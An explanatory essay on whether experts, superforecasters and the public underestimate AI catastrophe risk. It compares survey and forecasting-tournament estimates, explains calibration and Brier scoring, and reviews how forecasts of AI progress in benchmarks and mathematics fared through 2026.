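# Are forecasts of AI risk too complacent? Confidence, credibility and groupthink in the debate

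## What does the charge of complacency mean, and how could it be tested?

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, caused by artificial intelligence. Nobody has observed one, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that well-known researchers put the probability anywhere from effectively zero to 99%. Some researchers accuse experts and the public of complacency, meaning that they give the danger a lower probability, or a weaker response, than the available evidence supports. One proposed reason is that people who confidently dismiss the danger seem sober and well informed, while people who warn of it seem like cranks. Other researchers think that people who worry about AI have talked one another into exaggerating the danger.

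A dismissal is a public statement that AI catastrophe will not happen or is not worth worrying about, whether or not the speaker gives reasons. A warning is a public statement that such a catastrophe is likely enough to call for action.

### Four separate claims

The charge of complacency runs together four claims, which need different evidence:

- Capability claim: forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, are too slow.
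- Probability claim: the probabilities that people give to AI catastrophe are too low.
- Response claim: people do less about the danger than their own stated beliefs imply.
- Credibility claim: dismissals earn more belief than the reasons behind them deserve.

Someone could badly misjudge when a machine will match the best mathematicians and still be right that such a machine poses little danger. But forecasts of capability and of danger are related. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent months estimating threats to humanity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level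 or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, though the result was still low because they had started below half a percent. To be consistent, forecasters should raise their estimate of the danger when progress is faster than they expected, but the speed of progress doesn't determine by how much.

The response claim doesn't depend on the true probability, because it compares people's actions with their own estimates. But those estimates are a poor guide to what people think they ought to do. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who tell this story in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. In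 the tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed roughly eightfold, yet both groups made AI a priority for extra resources. A person may also give a high estimate and do nothing because she sees nothing useful to do, and a researcher who asks only for her estimate cannot tell her apart from someone who is complacent.

The credibility claim could be true even if AI is perfectly safe. If an audience believed a speaker because he sounded certain, and he had no argument, they trusted him more than his reasons deserved, even if he turns out to be right.

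### The charge and the opposite charge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the charge in November 2014 in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short comment for the website Edge. He recalled the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, and complained that other contributors were rebutting weak arguments about conscious, evil machines while ignoring the serious ones. He was blunter in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. There he wrote that the field, instead of debating the risk, had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial". His main evidence was a report by a group of leading AI researchers which called superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no argument, a real fault in the report. He guessed that the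 motive was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, challenged the capability claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the human range of abilities, was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that claims of distant AGI were not based on any model of progress, and that they partly reflected a wish to say what was socially acceptable. This is a single anecdote from an interested party, but any confident forecaster could fairly be asked the same question, including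 those who expect AGI soon. Yudkowsky thought most of their claims also lacked a model.

The opposite charge is as old. Russell was answering an Edge essay, *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that technologists who reject religion had rebuilt it around AI, with an end of days and a supreme being to hold in awe. Lanier thought that fear of AI drew attention away from nearer problems. If cheap drones were killing people, he said, it would matter little whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent them out, because the danger lies in the drones. The example depends on his judgement in 2014 that no algorithm was good enough to run such a campaign.

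Narayanan and Kapoor make the more careful version of the opposite charge, that forecasters' probabilities are too high. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, so both groups already lean towards alarm. Inside the AI safety community, they add, giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to signal commitment. They also point to an incentive in the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so one who is unsure does best to lean high. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that there are also reasons to expect estimates to be too low, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside, on the ground that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict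 AI. That is a view about policy and has no bearing on which way the estimates err.

Each of the four claims has an opposite: that forecasts predict AI progress too soon, that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too high, that people overreact, and that they believe warnings too readily.

### Who counts as an expert or a superforecaster

"AI expert" has no fixed meaning. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. Field surveyed people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had worked in it for a year, and 111 of the 1,090 he wrote to answered. In the tournament, analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and an "expert" might know about pathogens or nuclear weapons rather than AI. According to comments on the Forecasting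 Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction risks. So when experts are more worried than another group, part of the gap may come from who signed up.

People who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at predicting its progress. Grace and colleagues cite a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues were more hopeful about experts forecasting AI, because progress in many technologies has followed regular trends that experts could use.

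"Superforecaster" has a stricter definition. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each year it gave the name to the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and put them in teams. One good year might have been luck, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Those questions were about geopolitics and closed fairly soon. Nobody has yet tested superforecasters on events decades away.

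### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and four of them happen. A calibrated forecaster would expect about one. If the events were independent and each really had a 10% chance, four or more would happen in only about one in eighty such sets, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

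It matters whether the ten questions are independent. If all of them were about AI benchmarks, one unexpected advance in language models could decide several together, and the four misses would be closer to one mistake than to four.

The Brier score puts a number on the error. For each question, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap. Then average over the N questions:

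Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Each of the four events that happened adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the forecaster's score, and each of the six that did not happen adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 3.30 and the average 0.33. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. Answering 40% to everything would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 from the forecaster's score is the square of the calibration error (0.4 − 0.1).

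Some papers, such as *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), use an older version of the score that adds up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. This doubles every figure above. Under either version, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

### Why one unprecedented event is not enough

Calibration can only be measured across a set of forecasts, because the observed frequency of a single event is either 0% or 100% and can't match any forecast in between. Scoring a single forecast of extinction doesn't solve the problem, since nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred. If 2100 arrives without an AI catastrophe, a 10% forecast would get a Brier score (the squared error) of 0.01, and a 0.1% forecast would get 0.000001. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, even though one forecast put the risk a hundred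 times higher than the other.

Forecasters could cite their record on other questions to support a forecast about AI risk. That is reasonable when the questions are alike, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe is too unlike anything else. They point out that nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even one with a superb record on elections.

They add a thought experiment about rare events. Forecaster F knows and states the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every danger less likely than that, some of them enormously. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast separate sets of events, each would have to make something like a trillion forecasts before F was likely to have the better Brier score. The number is that large partly because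 the events are different. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel, and around 80,000 events would be enough. About 800 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, and roughly four of the 800 would happen, whereas G's 1% forecasts imply eight. That test is still hopeless in practice, because nobody has 800 settled questions about dangers that resemble AI catastrophe.

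A probability for a unique event can still be meaningful, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise. They argue that governments should not rely on numbers that no one can check. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that such numbers can be useful for policy. If no one can check an estimate of 5%, no one can show that it is too high or too low, so this problem supports neither charge.

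### The indirect tests that remain

AI forecasts that have already resolved are the most direct evidence on the capability claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 settled tournament questions and reports that both experts and superforecasters gave too little probability to the AI results that occurred. Both groups also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

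Across individuals, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. So although the experts were both less wrong about AI and more worried, the data do not show that worried forecasters have better judgement. The accuracy measure is also a crude test of judgement about AI, because it covers weapons and climate technology too. Short-run scores can also reward forecasters for dismissing everything if the few years they cover are quiet. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing changes.

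Instead of waiting to see whether forecasts come true, researchers can reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute lists among its main findings that the tournament participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This suggests that forecasts are too alarmist rather than too complacent. The evidence is weak, though, because people can predict a group's opinion well even when the whole group is wrong.

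Researchers can test the credibility claim by giving people the same message in a confident and a hesitant version and seeing which they believe. This would show whether people use a confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. If the researchers know the right answer, the experiment would also show whether the habit misleads people. No one knows the right answer about AI catastrophe, so an experiment can show that people are more likely to believe a confident forecast, but not that the forecast is wrong. The same habit would also make confident predictions of catastrophe more persuasive.

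Experts have dismissed many technologies that later succeeded, and many predicted dangers never arrived. A fair sample of both could provide a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, to use as a starting probability. But people retell stories about sceptics who were spectacularly wrong and forget the ones who were right. Yudkowsky, who relies on such stories, concedes that people also called powered flight decades away when it was decades away. Forecasters also have to decide which past cases resemble AI, and that choice can produce almost any base rate.

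A final kind of evidence concerns the groups themselves. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately doubt a view but each believes that the others accept it; Yudkowsky thinks something like this keeps worried people quiet in public. In an information cascade, people follow earlier speakers and ignore what they themselves know. In groupthink, as the psychologist Irving Janis described it, a close-knit group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Researchers can look for all three by comparing what people say in private with what they say in public, or by checking whether dissenters leave. If they find one, the number of people who hold an opinion becomes weaker evidence for it, but the opinion may still be correct. Cause and effect can also be hard to separate. Field found that the experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the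 concepts of AI safety research. Perhaps they are complacent because they have not read the arguments, or perhaps only people who already worry learn the concepts.

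## How much danger do experts, forecasters and the public say there is?

Most of the figures journalists quote for AI researchers' views come from one series of surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it four times since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024, when Grace's team wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 replied, and the team analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

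The best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to lead, at any point in the future, to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round.

The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few people near the middle change their minds.

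Many researchers allowed for a disaster from AI years before ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the results of Grace's team's 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents and asked a different question. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong, which means many allowed for a disaster without accepting the best-known argument for one.

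Respondents disagreed much more than the medians show. AI Impacts asked its main question in three slightly different versions, and in the 1,489 pooled answers from 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. Individual respondents also had mixed expectations. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

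### Can the researchers' numbers be trusted?

Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to take the survey in 2024 replied, down from 15% in 2023. If unworried researchers were more likely to ignore the invitation, the results exaggerate the field's concern. A reader made this objection in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suggesting that many researchers don't care much about AI risk and may never have opened the survey.

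Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023. She argues that low response rates are normal for very large mailing lists and that her team took steps against bias. It paid people to take part and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause.

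That reply addresses the suspicion that activists produced the 5%, but we still don't know what the researchers who deleted the email believe, and Grace concedes that some bias is hard to remove. It is also unclear whether any bias raises or lowers the estimate. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

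Non-response could have inflated the share of researchers who put the danger at 10% or more, which was 51% in 2024. If those researchers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field would still be about 34%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were slanted toward the viewpoint of people who already fear doom. AI Impacts points out that it used four wordings and got similar answers, and that half of the respondents had first considered everyday harms such as misinformation. But all four wordings mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects people's answers.

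O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to name their main concern in their own words. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. Grace notes that just 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted replied, a lower rate than in her own survey. The two surveys' results can both be right, because someone may give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about fake news from day to day. But a person who had thought hard about a 10% chance of losing everything would have good reason to put it first. Most of these probabilities are therefore probably not settled convictions, and Grace calls them only rough estimates.

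Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment that the *FAQ* discusses, Karger and colleagues (2023) first gave respondents the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk came out nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She is right about the whole numbers. The lightning example may also have lowered the answers, so the lower figure is no better evidence of what people believed.

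The AI Impacts results are also internally inconsistent. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen through human failure to control advanced AI, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The groups were made up of different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a gap between 5% and 10% is evidently within the noise of the method.

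The survey still supports Grace's modest claim that it is wrong to think nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Other surveys of experts

Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, and AI Impacts thinks its survey sample contains too few of them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says safety staff are overrepresented, so the films are not a substitute for a survey.

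The AI Impacts answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That share is no higher than the one AI Impacts found almost two years earlier. Because the survey had so few respondents and asked a vaguer question, it is weak evidence that researchers' estimates stayed the same despite the summer's alarming events.

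Some surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless safeguards improve. The threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, so this 10% is hardly comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts.

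### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much more demanding than a survey. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments before its members settled on their final forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

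The median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a lesser disaster, in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts.

Months of argument did little to close these gaps. If each group had regarded the other as equally well informed, both should have moved towards the middle. The experts may have thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI, and the superforecasters may have suspected that the experts had entered the field because they already feared AI. The tournament doesn't show which group had the better reason for holding its position. But the lack of movement counts against a simple version of the complacency charge, in which people are calm only because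 they have never heard the arguments. These superforecasters had heard them at length from people with a financial incentive to be convincing.

Their 0.4% estimate is old, however. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the speed of AI progress later surprised both groups.

### How much depends on who answers

People who work on AI safety are at the other extreme. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that community answered questions before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They are well informed, but most of them would have chosen other careers if they had thought the danger was negligible.

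Self-selection can push the estimates higher still. At a public event at Harvard University on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before anyone had spoken was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes much of the difference to who came, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in.

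| Group | When asked | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

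Part of the spread in the table comes from differences between the questions. Questions about disempowerment include outcomes that the tournament's definition of extinction left out, and a question without a deadline covers all future time. Neither difference can explain why superforecasters and experts who answered the same question ended up with such different estimates.

### What the public thinks

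In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. "Somewhat likely" doesn't correspond to a definite percentage, since one person may use it for 20% and another for 60%. But on any ordinary reading, people who gave these answers see more danger than the median AI researcher does.

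Later polls also found public concern about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure can't be compared with the 53% from a year earlier to show that fear rose, because the questions differed and a person can be very concerned about something she thinks unlikely. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites the Quinnipiac poll and compares five surveys, finding more negative than positive views in each. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow.

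The best source for comparing the public with experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP*. Over three years, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions about AI, many of which will resolve soon enough for the institute to score the answers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the spring 2026 round, both experts and superforecasters expected better overall effects from AI than the public did. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in 2025, when 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

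The public is gloomier even though it expects slower progress. The LEAP panel also predicted when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So expecting rapid progress can't explain the public's fear. People may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, or they may distrust AI companies.

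Someone can be hopeful about AI's overall effect and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it causes a catastrophe. The AI Impacts results suggest that many researchers hold roughly this view.

### Do people act on their fear?

SmarterArticles notes that most respondents in the YouGov data thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This contrast is poor evidence of complacency, because a user who gave up chatbots would lose something useful and barely reduce the danger, just as one person cancelling a flight barely affects the climate.

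Political behaviour is a better test, because governments could make a difference. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, according to NDTV. But a poll about AI alone won't show whether voters who want slower AI would still choose a candidate based on taxes or health care. Support for slowing down shows that the public would accept action, but it is little guide to whether they will demand any.

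In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. In the same survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If the people who answered these two questions were alike, at least 14% gave such an estimate and also preferred the current pace or a faster one.

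A researcher could defend that combination, which looks like complacency, by arguing that AI will save more lives than it endangers, or that a slowdown would only give the lead to someone less careful. The respondents' levels of concern are harder to reconcile with the probabilities they gave. Only 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained of the same mismatch in the 2023 results. Either many respondents don't take in how serious their own estimates are, or they don't fully believe them.

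### Who could be called complacent?

Judged by the probabilities people give, the charge of complacency fits the American public least. The public reports greater fear than most experts do, and if it is complacent at all, it is in not pressing for the slowdown it says it wants. It would also be unfair to accuse AI researchers as a group of dismissing the danger, although some of the half who gave a probability below 10% gave one close to zero.

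The superforecasters of 2022 could most plausibly be called too complacent, because they gave the lowest estimates and expected slower progress than has since occurred. Whether their 0.4% was too low depends on the strength of the arguments for catastrophe, which no survey can measure. The safety leaders could most plausibly be called too alarmed, since their 25% comes from a community that people join because they are worried.

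## Have forecasts of AI progress been too slow, and why?

By mid-2025, enough questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to compare the forecasts of superforecasters and domain experts with what happened.

### The tournament's AI questions

Four of the settled questions were about how well AI systems would perform. Three concerned the best results on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

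| Result reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each percentage is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as strong as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many questions, because AI would beat her median forecast about half the time. On four independent questions, she would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. But the questions weren't independent, since the same advances in language models raised several of the scores. If the four amount to one question, the chances rise to about one in ten and one in four. So the superforecasters probably underestimated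 the pace of progress, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

The Olympiad forecasts have very poor Brier scores, where lower is better. The superforecasters gave an AI gold medal a 2.3% chance and scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, while the experts gave it 8.6% and scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score was only slightly better. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored better, with 0.0005 to the experts' 0.007.

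The experts' better forecasts on AI may reflect optimism about their own field rather than a better understanding of it. Perhaps people who work on a technology usually expect a lot of it, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were more accurate. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters on the climate questions, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

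Neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the algorithm.

The next batch of tournament questions will settle in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

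### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The tournament's participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT's release, so a single unlucky surprise might explain their errors. That explanation doesn't apply to the LEAP panel, whose members began forecasting in 2025.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is on the panel and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype, so a finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow helps his case. But he counts his own misses, and most of his evidence consists of numbers that others can check.

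FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The best AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, which was again well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

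The panel also forecast time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a round of the panel on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

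In under three weeks, AI made most of the progress that the panel had forecast for eight months. This comparison overstates the speed, because METR tests models some time after developers build them, so the 1.5-hour starting point was probably out of date when the panellists saw it. But forecasters who know about this lag can allow for it. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

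The panel underestimated some commercial effects as well. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's "almost everyone" has an important exception. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If fear of AI leads people to exaggerate its progress, this group should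 have overestimated it.

Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems scored so that a human expert's baseline is 1, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They underestimated progress on computer use (they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%) and on cybersecurity competitions (62% and 82%). Overall, these worried forecasters predicted the benchmarks well, and their larger errors were underestimates of progress.

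The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is about the score for answering 50% each time. These questions are more relevant to AI catastrophe than a maths benchmark is, but they partly test whether forecasters can guess how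 a company will rate itself.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them at the time of the survey.

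AI solved the second 28 years ahead of that median. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. It released the proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had put the system to work on all six remaining problems a week earlier, and as many as 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

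Ten weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version only in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see even that in his lifetime.

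The median researcher put a 50% chance on a date before 2054, which left room for 2026. A human mathematician was behind the Riemann proof, so someone could argue that it doesn't count as AI solving a problem. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to dismiss. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on closely related problems with Alpöge for nearly a year, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that the pair had entered into its products. OpenAI said its system had not looked up their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. Even if it had, the pair were using AI themselves, and the proof still came in 2026.

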